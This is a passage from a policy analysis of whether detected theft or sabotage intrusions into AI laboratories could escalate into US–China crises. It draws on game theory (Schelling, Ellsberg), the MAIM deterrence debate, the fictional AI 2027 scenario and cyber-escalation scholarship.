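| Counter-intrusion | Finding the copy and any plans | Preparation for sabotage | 33% |
| Threat | Deterring sabotage | An excuse for a first strike | 50% |

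By the end, the thief thinks there is an even chance of an attack, even though the Americans have taken only steps they consider defensive. Each side now has some reason to worry about who would act first.

The scenario depends on the thief misunderstanding the effects of its own behaviour. The thief knows that it stole a model, and a frightened victim would probably take most of these steps even if it had no intention of attacking. A thief that kept this in mind would learn much less from each step, and its estimate might barely rise. If the thief instead assumed that its victim must know no further harm was intended, it would make the mistake that Acheson made about NATO.

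The misunderstanding could also arise in a more ordinary way, because intelligence services keep their operations secret from most of their own governments. The officials in Beijing who learn of the American counter-intrusion may not know about the theft that provoked it. To them, the counter-intrusion would look like an unprovoked attack on a Chinese company, and the American threat would make no sense.

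Under the definition of a crisis, the scenario is at most a near crisis until its late stages. Both governments see high stakes from the start, and the halted run and the stolen copy create deadlines. But neither government has much reason to expect fighting until after the counter-intrusion and the threat.

### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of a model theft is a fictional scenario, *AI 2027*, which the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and several colleagues published in April 2025. It describes a race between a leading American company, "OpenBrain", and its Chinese rival, "DeepCent". In the part set in February 2027, OpenBrain shows the US government a new model, Agent-2, which is only slightly worse at hacking than the best humans and can run as thousands of copies. China's leaders then order their spies to steal the model.

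An AI system that monitors OpenBrain's traffic notices the transfer. The company tells the White House, and the signs of a state operation are unmistakable. The government places military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team to prevent more thefts. In retaliation, the president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent. The attacks do little immediate damage, because China has already moved 40% of its AI compute to a heavily protected site with no outside connections. Both countries then move forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious, while DeepCent hurries to get Agent-2 running.

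Like the worked scenario, the episode runs from an alert to tighter security and then to action inside the rival's networks, but nobody misreads the situation. The Americans know who took the model and retaliate for the theft itself, without asking whether the intruders also planned sabotage. The Chinese rightly fear an attack on their laboratory, since one does take place. The episode therefore illustrates escalation through punishment, which could happen even if defenders could always distinguish thieves from saboteurs.

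The story gives little detail on some difficult steps. The president's attack comes soon after the theft, so American operatives either broke into DeepCent very fast or already had access. If they already had access, China's precautions look more like a response to a real danger than secrecy for its own sake. The government also gets a clear answer about who was responsible, seemingly in a very short time, which real investigators seldom manage.

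Moving forces around Taiwan arguably makes this a full crisis, since it raises the prospect of military conflict. But the detected theft and failed sabotage do not start a war in this episode, even though the story is about an extremely tense race, and the next month's entry is mostly about research breakthroughs.

The scenario's dates should not be taken as a forecast. By its own account, its uncertainty increases substantially after 2026, and a note added in July 2025 moved the median date for AI that can replace the best programmers a year and a half later. One of its supporting papers, AI 2027's *Security Forecast*, considers employees who leak secrets, as spies or under coercion, as well as network intruders. A laboratory that had closed every account an intruder used might still employ such a person, and so might remain afraid after a successful eviction.

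In a later story by the same group, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, China again steals Agent-2, in a successful but "not subtle" operation. In both versions, the thieves accept that the victim will notice. In the later story they are over six months behind, which may be why they value one copy now more than the chance of quieter thefts in future.

### Where the sequence would normally stop

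Many thefts would never start this sequence because the laboratory would not notice them. In other cases, the sequence might end inside the company. A laboratory that found an intruder, closed the compromised accounts and saw no sign of damage could treat the intrusion as an ordinary breach, especially if it was unsure how much the intruder had taken.

If the government became involved, its investigators would probably conclude that this was espionage, since theft is the more likely explanation in most versions of the calculation. Governments have well-practised responses to espionage, such as public accusations, criminal charges and sanctions. For example, American agencies responded to Chinese companies' distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok with a public warning, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Stealing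 weights would be more serious, but the government could respond in the same way.

A government that detects a theft may not know who did it. Generous and colleagues list the loss of confident attribution among the ways deterrence could fail, because a state that does not expect to be caught has little to fear. They are right about deterrence, but after a single theft the same uncertainty could prevent a crisis, because the government would not know whom to threaten.

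Good protection may be the most dependable way to stop the escalation. Suppose sabotage would do twenty times as much harm as some drastic step to prevent it. Taking that step is then worthwhile once the chance of sabotage exceeds 5%. If the laboratory first moves its checkpoints to safety, sabotage might do only four times as much harm as the step, and the threshold rises to 25%. The victim no longer needs to act on a small suspicion, even though it has learned nothing new about the intruder.

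A counter-intrusion might also calm matters. If American officers found the copied model running but no sign of a plan for sabotage, they could advise against making a threat. The Chinese side might never discover the intrusion, or might recognise it as ordinary spying and respond only by improving its own security. The two governments could also talk to each other.

To escalate beyond this point, leaders would have to choose to threaten or use force over damage that had not happened. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world where states hold back each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage, but they list whether sabotage would prompt further escalation as an open research question. Past restraint after cyberattacks gives some reason to think that leaders would stop here.

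For a theft to become a crisis, all of these brakes would have to fail. Suppose four remain after a theft is detected, and each has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, all four would fail only about 6% of the time. But they probably would not be independent, because a government convinced that AI will decide who dominates the world would be more likely to suspect sabotage, consider ordinary protection inadequate, reject a mild response and accept the risk of war. If that belief alone determined whether each brake failed, the chance of all four failing would be closer to 50%.

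## When mutual intrusions reward striking first

A government may find a rival's intruders in its laboratories while its own intruders are in the rival's. It may then wonder whether it would be safer to sabotage the rival first. That depends on how much it fears a strike and how much it would lose by waiting for one.

### Preemption and prevention

A state strikes preemptively when it believes the other side is about to attack, and preventively when it expects no attack soon but thinks the other side will be more dangerous later. Karl Mueller of RAND draws this distinction in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) and notes that a preemptive war may be legal, whereas a merely preventive one usually isn't. He thinks prevention is the more relevant danger in the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI),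 meaning AI that does a broad range of important tasks better than people.

A detected intrusion can strengthen either motive for striking first. An implant in a training cluster suggests an attack may be coming, which is a reason for preemption. A stolen model suggests the thief will soon be stronger, which is a reason for preventive action before that happens. Proof that the intruders have no orders to cause damage would calm a government that feared an imminent attack, but not one that feared losing the race.

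### Schelling's burglar

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed preemption in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper whose title he reused for a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. Schelling (1980) opens the chapter with an armed householder who goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to, and so on. Each side's fear seems able to increase the other's until one attacks, though neither wanted to.

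Schelling asked whether this could happen to rational players, and found that it happens less easily than it seems. In his example, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, suffering one at −0.5 and a simultaneous attack at 0. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, because its leaders are irrational, others have misjudged what those leaders want, or somebody launches by mistake. If that chance is 20% on both sides, each can expect 0.64 from holding back and 0.4 from attacking, so both hold back. At 80%, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack.

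The players' choices change when the basic risk that one of them will attack passes 50%. If the risk is lower for both, each can see that the other has no sufficient reason to attack, so fear of the other side's fear adds nothing. If it is higher for just one player, the other attacks in self-defence, and the first, expecting this, attacks too. Suspicion does not build up gradually in this game, because a basic risk too small to cause an attack by itself does not affect what the players choose.

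The spiral returns if fear makes the players more likely to attack by mistake, as a nervous householder might. Schelling's military equivalent is a warning system that can mistake a bomber for a seagull or a seagull for a bomber. A state that becomes more worried about a surprise attack will respond on less evidence, so it is more likely to respond to a seagull. Its rival then has more to fear and starts to respond on less evidence too.

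A simplified version shows how much the strength of this reaction matters. Suppose each side's chance of striking is 5%, to allow for mistakes, plus half of what it estimates the other's chance to be. Both chances will settle at 10%. If each side instead adds nine-tenths of the other's chance, they will settle at 50%, and if each adds all of it, they will keep rising.

Laboratories have the same kind of warning system. Their monitoring may misclassify theft as sabotage, or an ordinary crash as an attack. Schelling also observed that a group of rational people who disagree can behave like the nervous householder, because the chance that a majority will favor attacking rises with the threat. Unreliable warnings or a divided government are therefore enough to produce his spiral, even if the leaders are rational.

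### A game between two intruders

Suppose two states each have working access to the other's training clusters. Each must decide whether to sabotage the other's clusters ("strike") or refrain ("hold"), without knowing what the other will do. The numbers are illustrative.

| | The other holds | The other strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A state that holds gets** | 10 | 0 |
| **A state that strikes gets** | 6 | 2 |

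This is a Stag Hunt, since each side's best outcome is for both to hold. Both will hold if each expects the other to, but if each expects the other to strike, both will strike and get 2 each.

Let *p* be the chance that the other side will strike. Holding is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average, and striking is worth 6(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Striking is the better choice when *p* is more than two-thirds. If striking alone were worth 9 instead of 6, the threshold would fall to one-third. As the value of striking alone approaches the value of peace, a smaller chance of being attacked is enough to justify striking first.

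Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND economist writing about nuclear war, called this threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He warned that when the critical risk is low, a strike can be a rational response even to the highly ambiguous alarms that any warning system occasionally generates. His version assumes that a state that strikes always strikes first. With the numbers above, that would lower the thresholds from 67% to 40% and from 33% to 10%. For laboratories, the milder version with the higher thresholds is probably more realistic, because wrecking a rival's cluster does not remove the rival's implants from one's own.

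Detecting an intrusion can raise a government's estimate of the chance that its rival will strike above the threshold for striking first. Suppose the estimate starts at 25%. The government's laboratory then finds an intruder able to corrupt its training data, and the government judges this discovery three times as likely if a strike is coming as if one is not. The estimate rises to 50%, which is enough to justify striking if an unanswered strike is worth 9, but not if it is worth 6. A second, independent sign of the same strength would raise the estimate to 75%, which is enough in either case.

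But a government that has intruders in its rival's clusters should already suspect that the rival has intruders in its own, so finding them should hardly change its estimate. A change in behaviour would be better evidence, such as an intruder who had only watched for months starting to interfere with the backups.

In the same game, prevention by one side can cause preemption by the other. Suppose the weaker state expects to lose the race, so peace is worth only 5 to it. It now does better by striking whatever the leader does, so it would strike even if it were certain of never being attacked. The leader still values peace at 10, but if it understands the weaker state's position, it will expect a strike and strike too, because it then gets 2 by striking and 0 by waiting.

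Theft might prevent this. If the weaker state can keep close by copying the leader's models, peace might be worth 8 to it, and it would strike only if it put the chance of an attack above 50%. Similarly, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) suggest that states with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if they lost hope of disrupting their rivals' development or stealing their best models. Completely stopping theft could therefore remove one reason for restraint.

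### Whether sabotage gives a lasting advantage

How much a state gains by striking alone depends on how long the damage lasts. If the victim's checkpoints survive, the saboteur may gain only a few hours or days. Damage to chips or cooling equipment could last longer, because the victim would have to find replacements.

The delay also has to be longer than the victim's lead. Suppose the leader is three months ahead. Sabotage that delays it by one month leaves it two months ahead, while a five-month delay puts the attacker two months ahead. If the leader retaliates by inflicting an equal delay, it regains its three-month lead, and both sides have lost five months.

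Even that result may suit the weaker side, because it delays the outcome that side fears. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. The threat of equal damage in return may do little to deter such a state.

Jason Ross Arnold writes in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that at least a dozen laboratories in the United States are developing frontier models. Sabotaging one might give the lead to another American company. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

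Hendrycks and Khoja think AI development is much easier to disrupt. They point to lax security at most laboratories and to data centres so large and hot that they would be hard to put underground. They also argue that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Both positions have a good case behind them, since Mazarr is writing about the difficulty of shutting down a whole country's AI industry, and Hendrycks and Khoja about a state's ability to interrupt a particular project. Their example of a delay lasting years, though, depends on blocking the supply of hardware, which an intruder in a training cluster could not do.

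A short delay could still be decisive if advances in AI speed up further advances. A month lost at the start of such a process might matter more than a year lost before it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes how a small lead could grow rapidly once one side automates AI research. The leader could then use its advantage to interfere with its rivals' AI development.

Mazarr expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at most things, to emerge in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Scientific discoveries would still need testing, and factories would have to make the resulting products. In that case, no single training run would be worth a war. In the game above, an unanswered strike would be worth 9 or more if leaders expected a self-reinforcing lead, but 6 or less if they expected the gradual progress Mazarr describes. He acknowledges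 that leaders who wrongly expected a sudden leap might still be tempted to strike.

Schelling concluded from his own version of the game that a state that does not want a war may benefit from being unable to surprise its rival, because the rival then has less reason to attack out of fear. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same logic, a government with no plans for sabotage should be glad if its rival's checkpoints are safe.

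### Access that defenders may remove

A state can be fairly confident that it will still have the missiles it hides in submarines next month, but it cannot be that confident about an implant in someone else's network, because a software update or a careful administrator may remove it.

In the game so far, a state struck while holding cannot hit back. If its access to the rival's clusters survives, it can retaliate and get 2 instead of 0, the same as if both had struck. The table shows how much a state must fear being struck before striking is its better choice.

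| Chance that a state could still retaliate | Threshold if striking alone is worth 6 | Threshold if striking alone is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 67% | 33% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% |
| 100% | Striking never pays | Striking never pays |

A state that is certain it can retaliate has no reason to preempt, however much it fears an attack. Ellsberg saw this advantage in missile submarines and other protected nuclear forces. He contrasted them with a plan to put fixed, unprotected missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could have destroyed these missiles, so they would have added little to American retaliation but much to an American first strike. They would have given the Soviet Union both more to fear and more reason to attack. An implant that defenders could find at any moment has the same fault, because its owner can be sure of using it only by acting early.

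Suppose a state with secure access to its rival's networks learns that the rival is about to search them for intruders. The state may soon lose the ability to retaliate, which would move it from the bottom row of the table to the top one. Striking is still worthwhile only if it puts the chance of an attack above 67% or 33%, but if it already does, it has a strong reason to strike before the search succeeds. It may also see the search as an attempt to disarm it before an attack, even if the search is a routine precaution.

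Perishable access also makes an attacker doubt that a strike will work. The intruder may have misunderstood the backups, or the defenders may have found the implant and be watching it. Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of failing, and the victim would trace a failed strike and retaliate. A failed strike would then leave the attacker with 2, or with 0 if the other side was striking anyway. The thresholds rise from 67% to 86% and, where the temptation to strike was greatest, from 33% to 82%.

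This doubt would not restrain anyone who had nothing to lose by failing. Mueller points out that a low chance of success does little to deter an attack that takes few resources, and some ways of attacking AI targets take very few. The attacker's main risk may be that the victim will work out who did it.

Schelling noticed that this kind of uncertainty can be calming. If the householder and the burglar both know that the burglar's ammunition may be wet, each has less reason to shoot first. In the same volume as Mueller, the political scientist James Fearon makes a similar argument about military networks. If each side has penetrated the other's systems, neither can be confident that a complex operation will go as planned, and Fearon thinks this might be "a mild force for peace" as long as it is roughly symmetrical. The situation would be much less peaceful if one side learned to remove all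 the other's implants while disrupting the other's communications.

In ordinary times, when a government can wait and has no particular reason to expect an attack, doubt therefore probably outweighs the pressure to act. The danger is greatest when a government already expects an attack and is losing access it had counted on for retaliation.

### The intelligence a strike would sacrifice

A state that hopes to keep stealing a rival laboratory's models has a reason not to wreck the laboratory. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies reach AGI first, expecting to make better use of the technology. Such a "fast follower" would prioritize stealing the results of American research, and would find a preventive attack counterproductive. He adds that Chinese leaders may doubt that Washington could effectively control AGI developed by a private laboratory, which would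 make an American lead less frightening to them.

Suppose that in the game an unanswered strike is worth 9 to an attacker that loses no intelligence by striking, but only 7 to one that does. Accounting for that loss raises the threshold for striking from 33% to 60%. The intruder's access therefore alarms the victim but also gives the intruder a reason to leave the laboratory running.

The reason to prefer theft to sabotage becomes weaker once the victim has found the intruder, or if the laboratory is about to finish a model that could put the thief permanently behind. A government that had chosen theft for years might switch to sabotage in the last week of a training run.

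### Root's sequence of games

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Philip Root (2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games between the United States and China. The first is a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation produces the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, because neither country can then do better by changing only its own choice.

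In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both countries choose sabotage because it is the better choice whatever the rival does. The two-player game above would become a Prisoner's Dilemma if an unanswered strike were worth 12 instead of 6. A state would then do better by striking, whether its rival was peaceful (12 instead of 10) or hostile (2 instead of 0). Both would strike and get 2 each, although each would have got 10 if neither had struck.

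Root's first game therefore differs from the Stag Hunt in whether a government prefers peace to crippling a rival that has left it alone. A government might prefer to cripple the rival if it cares more about staying ahead than about its own growth. It would be less likely to do so if it expected both sides to recover quickly from sabotage.

This difference also determines whether misreading an intruder's purpose matters. In Root's first game, each country would sabotage the other even with perfect information about the other's intruders, so neither has a harmless purpose that the other could misread. Evidence about an intruder's purpose can prevent a strike only if the victim would prefer peace once it felt safe.

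Root then adds repeated play, the possibility of preemptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes competition and instability worse. The result for repeated play is the most surprising, because players who will meet again can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish defectors. That threat is weaker if one breakthrough could end the contest, since the loser may not be able to retaliate. Finally, Root includes risks that build up for both countries, such as misuse, the spread of dangerous models and AI that doesn't do what its makers intended. These risks could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate on stopping proliferation.

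A race can become a Prisoner's Dilemma without any sabotage. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), also for RAND, models two countries that can choose only between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one country develops AGI first, but the other still gets some benefit. Both are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model is useful mainly as a reminder that countries that don't sabotage each other may still race dangerously.

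*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares such a race with a nuclear stand-off. In its nuclear case, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize is larger than

(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

where *π* is the chance of disarming the other side, *D* is the damage suffered if that fails and *I* is the cost of striking. Take a cost of 1 and damage of 100. With a 90% chance of success, the prize has to be worth about 12. With a 10% chance, it has to be worth 910. Secure retaliation makes *π* very small, so almost no prize is large enough.

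The paper argues that the race to deploy AGI has no such restraint. A country that waits does not make a catastrophe any less likely, because its rival may go ahead anyway, so even the prospect of an enormous disaster does not make it more cautious. This argument applies less well to sabotage, because a state that refrains may keep the means to retaliate, and its rival may hold back for that reason. The paper's pessimism would apply to sabotage only if access were so easily lost that a state struck first could never retaliate.

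### Deterrence through open vulnerability

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that rival states use their vulnerability to each other as a deterrent, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). They expected states to refrain from bidding for AI dominance because rivals would sabotage the project, either by quietly degrading training runs or by physically attacking data centres. Under MAIM, a government that found an intruder in its AI projects would also have more reason to suspect planned sabotage.

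Barnett and Scher explain that MAIM would require laboratories to be secure enough to keep models from non-state groups but weak enough for governments to see each other's progress and sabotage it. On RAND's scale, that is roughly the gap between SL3 and SL4, and the leading American laboratories are reportedly near the bottom of it. A government able to enter a laboratory to watch or sabotage it could often steal from it too, so under MAIM it would remain unclear whether an intrusion was meant for theft or sabotage.

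Hendrycks and Khoja give some reasons why intrusions might be less alarming under MAIM. They say that intelligence agencies and military hackers spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it even when the stakes are low. If both governments openly accepted this, they would learn little from finding an implant. They would also understand that its owner meant to use it only against a dangerous project, so a laboratory that was not running one would have less to fear.

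This depends on both sides agreeing about what is dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja's main example is a large fleet of AIs developing the next generation of AI with full autonomy. They do not think the line has to be exact, since ambiguous threats can deter and governments can clarify them through continuing talks. They note that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to sufficiently destructive cyberattacks on infrastructure, and that no one has brought down the US power grid. This is fairly weak evidence that ambiguous threats deter, because it is hard to know whether anyone would have attacked the grid without the threat. A blackout is also much easier to recognise than a certain stage of AI research inside someone else's laboratory.

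Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM soon after it appeared, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They expected each side to scrutinise the other with near-paranoid intensity, because neither could tell when the critical moment had come, and thought the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr, who later quoted this passage, adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to disarm the other by striking first, he argues, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal means of enforcement.

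Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also compares MAIM unfavourably with nuclear deterrence, in which a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such comparisons judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Because it relies on preemption instead of retaliation, it needs neither a secure second strike nor certainty about who was responsible. By Mueller's definitions, most of what they describe is prevention rather than preemption. Their reply deals with the comparison with nuclear deterrence, but it does not remove the risk that states would strike too readily. They accept that states would act whenever they perceived an imminent threat, and their critics worry that those perceptions would often be wrong.

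Arnold explains why governments might misjudge a rival's progress in AI. They can count chips and data centres, but may not be able to detect better algorithms this way, and the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Progress may also come faster than spies can report it, and it may be spread across many laboratories. Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They could also make the opposite mistake and miss a real breakthrough.

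Arnold derives from this a "preemptive spiral", in which each side feels it must attack because it expects the other to. Schelling's analysis suggests that the spiral is not inevitable, since expecting an attack does not by itself make the expectation grow. But a faulty warning system could make it grow, and poor observation combined with fear of missing a breakthrough is that kind of system. If governments respond to uncertainty by demanding less evidence before they sabotage a rival, the rival will have good reason to do the same.

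Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is fair, and they also propose talks and verification to reduce the uncertainty. But MAIM could still make a particular discovery more frightening. A government that found foreign intruders in its training cluster would know that the state behind them had publicly endorsed sabotage in some circumstances. It would then have to judge whether that state believed those circumstances had arrived.

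MAIM adds another plausible reason to copy a model. Arnold observes that spying to monitor a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing the secrets needed to overtake it. Copying a rival's weights and testing them would be one good way to find out how capable its model is. A thief could therefore claim, perhaps truthfully, to have been monitoring compliance.

Limited sabotage would be harder still to interpret. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to begin with mild interventions that signal their discomfort and their willingness to go further. They are probably right that the risk of sabotage can deter a project even if nobody can identify the saboteur. But a warning works only if the recipient recognises it and knows who sent it. A laboratory might blame a corrupted training run on a software fault and carry on, and its rival might think the laboratory had ignored the warning. Or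 the laboratory might recognise the sabotage but mistake it for the start of a much larger attack.

The regime could also make ordinary defence look threatening. MAIM's proponents advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja say a state that hardened its project while rejecting transparency and negotiation would confirm its belligerent intentions. Mazarr instead proposes that states pledge not to attack each other's AI projects while making their own harder to disrupt.

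In the earlier scenario of a stolen checkpoint, the thief was hardly alarmed when the laboratory shut it out. Under MAIM, the thief would lose both a source of secrets and the access it relied on to stop a bid for dominance. It might suspect that the laboratory was closing its network to make such a bid. The laboratory could try to avoid this impression by protecting its weights against theft while leaving its training clusters open to disruption. But the same access to a cluster often allows both theft and sabotage, so locking out thieves would probably also lock out the saboteurs on whom the deterrent depends.

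## Evidence on whether intrusions lead to escalation

Discovering an intrusion could push two governments towards conflict, but several scholars think this almost never happens, and most of the public record supports them. It is less clear how far that record applies to intrusions into networks that a government considers vital, especially during a crisis.

### Why sceptics expect restraint

Jon Lindsay's main argument in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues is that hacking is too useful for spying to waste on sabotage. Sabotage may fail, and a failed attempt reveals the intruder's methods, so the intruder can no longer use them to spy. Failed spying is less serious because the spy can often replace the lost source with some effort and has not necessarily shown hostile intent. A state that could do either will therefore usually prefer to keep spying.

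Suppose access to a laboratory yields intelligence worth 1 unit a month, and the intruder expects to keep it for a year. If sabotage has an even chance of working and ends the access either way, it is the better choice only if success is worth more than 24 units. If the intruder expects the defenders to close the access within a month, that threshold falls to 2 units. Lindsay's argument is therefore strongest when the intruder feels secure and weakest when the victim has just noticed something wrong.

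Lindsay also argues that rivals learn from spying on each other. During the Cold War, each side found out what the other cared about and where it would resist. He cites research by Brendan Green and Austin Long on American plans that relied on intrusive clandestine intelligence to destroy Soviet nuclear forces. As the Soviets detected these efforts, they better understood their own disadvantages. A victim might even make concessions to avoid fighting if an intrusion shows that the intruder would win a war or cares more about the dispute.

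This second argument is less reassuring when applied to AI, because a government that believed a lead in AI would be decisive might see any concession as losing the whole contest. But finding an intruder also reveals a weakness that the victim can often repair, so the victim may decide to fix its networks and carry on.

Joshua Rovner, a political scientist who studies intelligence, describes cyber conflict in general as an intelligence contest, in which rivals compete mainly to collect information and use it to improve their position. Governments expect such contests in peacetime and have long experience with them. But the contest Rovner describes includes sabotage as well as spying, so an intrusion can be part of it and still do harm.

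Erica Lonergan and Shawn Lonergan argue that a government that wants to escalate by hacking may lack access to a suitable target when it needs one, cannot be sure what an operation will do, and will often cause only limited damage. Attacking a target it can access may also mean giving up the intelligence that access provides. A victim of model theft that wanted to wreck the thief's data centres by hacking would face all these difficulties, unless it already had access to their networks.

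### Buchanan's reply

Writing in 2018, Buchanan agreed that no state had ever answered a cyberattack with a military strike, and that the vast majority of operations stay in the "grey zone" between peace and war. But he called the evidence mixed, because officials have sometimes mistaken minor incidents for serious ones. He feared that this would happen during an existing crisis, when policymakers might be less restrained than usual.

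Buchanan adds that restraint depends on who is in office. He thought the Obama administration had perhaps been too cautious about Russian hacking during the 2016 election, and he expected historians to find the Trump White House less reserved. If he is right, restraint under one set of leaders is only a rough guide to how their successors will act.

Lindsay points out that Buchanan's own opening example, an American spy plane that flew into Soviet airspace by mistake during the Cuban Missile Crisis, did not lead to war. The case shows that leaders can tolerate an alarming intrusion at a very dangerous moment, but a single peaceful outcome doesn't mean the risk was small.

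In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis note that pessimists can point to attacks on hospitals, elections and a power grid in winter, and to NotPetya, Russian malware that did serious damage around the world. Optimists answer that none of these led to an armed response. Healey and Jervis think the effect of hacking depends on the situation. In calm periods it can give states a way to compete without fighting, but the same capabilities may make a severe crisis worse. This seems the best way to reconcile Lindsay with Buchanan, since most of Lindsay's evidence comes from ordinary times and Buchanan is mainly worried about exceptional ones.

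### What the incident record can rule out

In the introduction to the roundtable, Joseph Nye reports that the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had listed almost 200 state-sponsored operations by 16 countries since 2005. According to Lindsay, states hit by disruptive attacks or large spying campaigns have done nothing, imposed sanctions, or retaliated covertly and with restraint. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, whom Lindsay counts among the sceptics, compiled their own data set of incidents between rival states and also found that victims usually respond mildly or not at all.

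The one partial exception since then came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers. The strike shows that a government already in a fight may treat hackers as a military target. It is not a case of hacking starting a war, because Israel and Hamas were already exchanging fire and Hamas is not a state.

None of about 200 operations provoked a military response, which is strong evidence that the risk per operation is low, though not that it is zero. If each operation independently had a 1.5% chance of provoking a military response, the chance of seeing none in 200 would be about 5%. The record is therefore hard to reconcile with a risk much above 1.5%.

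The record is far less informative about the cases that worry Buchanan, in which intruders reach the most vital systems during an unstable crisis. Lindsay himself notes that most known intrusions did not do this. If only five of the 200 did, the lack of a military response to any of them would, by the same test, be compatible with a risk as high as 45%. Most successful spying stays secret, so the true number of harmless intrusions is probably much higher than 200. That makes the average risk lower still, but adds little evidence about the cases that worry Buchanan.

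These figures also measure a narrow outcome. One of the 48 propositions Lohn discusses is that cyber conflict escalates within cyberspace but has not yet escalated out of it. Two governments could ruin each other's training runs for years without using armed force, and scholars mainly interested in war might regard this as restraint even though the laboratories would not.

Past restraint may also be partly due to how little hackers have been able to achieve. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, identifies three characteristics that have confined most publicly known operations to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three to different degrees. If hacking becomes more effective at causing serious damage, victims will have more reason to fear future intrusions than they had to fear past ones.

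### Nuclear command systems as a parallel

The closest parallel to an intrusion into an AI laboratory is probably an intrusion into a nuclear command system, the sensors, computers and communications that leaders use to detect an attack and order a response. A state might enter a rival's system only to find out whether the rival was preparing to launch. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has warned that the rival could mistake this spying for preparation to disable the system before a first strike. The risk is greater when the same satellites or radars also serve conventional forces, because an intruder interested only in a conventional war would also be inside part of the nuclear system.

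A victim that expects to lose control of its weapons may feel it has to use them first. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, quote a 1987 warning of this by Ashton Carter, later the US defence secretary, and a similar one from a 2021 Carnegie paper. They also adopt Acton's definition of crisis stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first. The equivalent for AI laboratories would be the absence of incentives to sabotage first.

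| | Nuclear command system | AI laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| **Why a rival would spy there** | To get warning of an attack | To copy a model or follow the victim's progress |
| **Worst result of sabotage** | The victim cannot answer a nuclear attack | The victim loses months of work and perhaps its lead |
| **Time to decide** | Possibly minutes | Usually days or more |
| **What striking first might achieve** | Destroying weapons before the rival can use them | Delaying the rival, while its implants stay in place |
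| **Who runs the system** | The armed forces | Usually a private company |

The ambiguity that worries Acton is present in both cases, because a defender may find an intruder whose access could be used either to spy or to disable something the government thinks it cannot do without. The pressure to act largely does not carry over to AI. A government that loses a training run can still defend its territory and can usually take days to investigate. Theft is also an obvious and less alarming explanation for an intruder in systems that hold valuable models.

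An AI laboratory is in one respect more worrying than a nuclear command system. It attracts far more intruders and has weaker defences, so governments will have more chances to misjudge an intrusion. A government that expected AI to give its rival the means to disarm it might also come to see a laboratory much as it sees a nuclear command system, although the loss from an intrusion would still arrive more slowly.

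Schneider (2026) argues that the structure of a network affects the risk of escalation. A highly centralised command system is efficient, but its dependence on a few nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Complexity and the mixing of nuclear with other functions make inadvertent or accidental escalation more likely. A country that trained its best model on one enormous cluster would have a similar problem with centralisation. Spreading the work across many sites would make a single act of sabotage less rewarding, but it might also make it harder for the laboratory to tell an attack from a fault.

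### War games on hacking nuclear command

Lindsay's review describes an earlier series of war games run by Jacquelyn Schneider, in which American civilian policymakers and military personnel played the leaders of a state in an imaginary crisis. The players avoided cyber operations early in a crisis because these seemed too provocative, and later because conventional weapons seemed more effective. Because the games concerned the choice to attack, they support the view that leaders are cautious about hacking, but they do not show how leaders react to discovering that they have been hacked.

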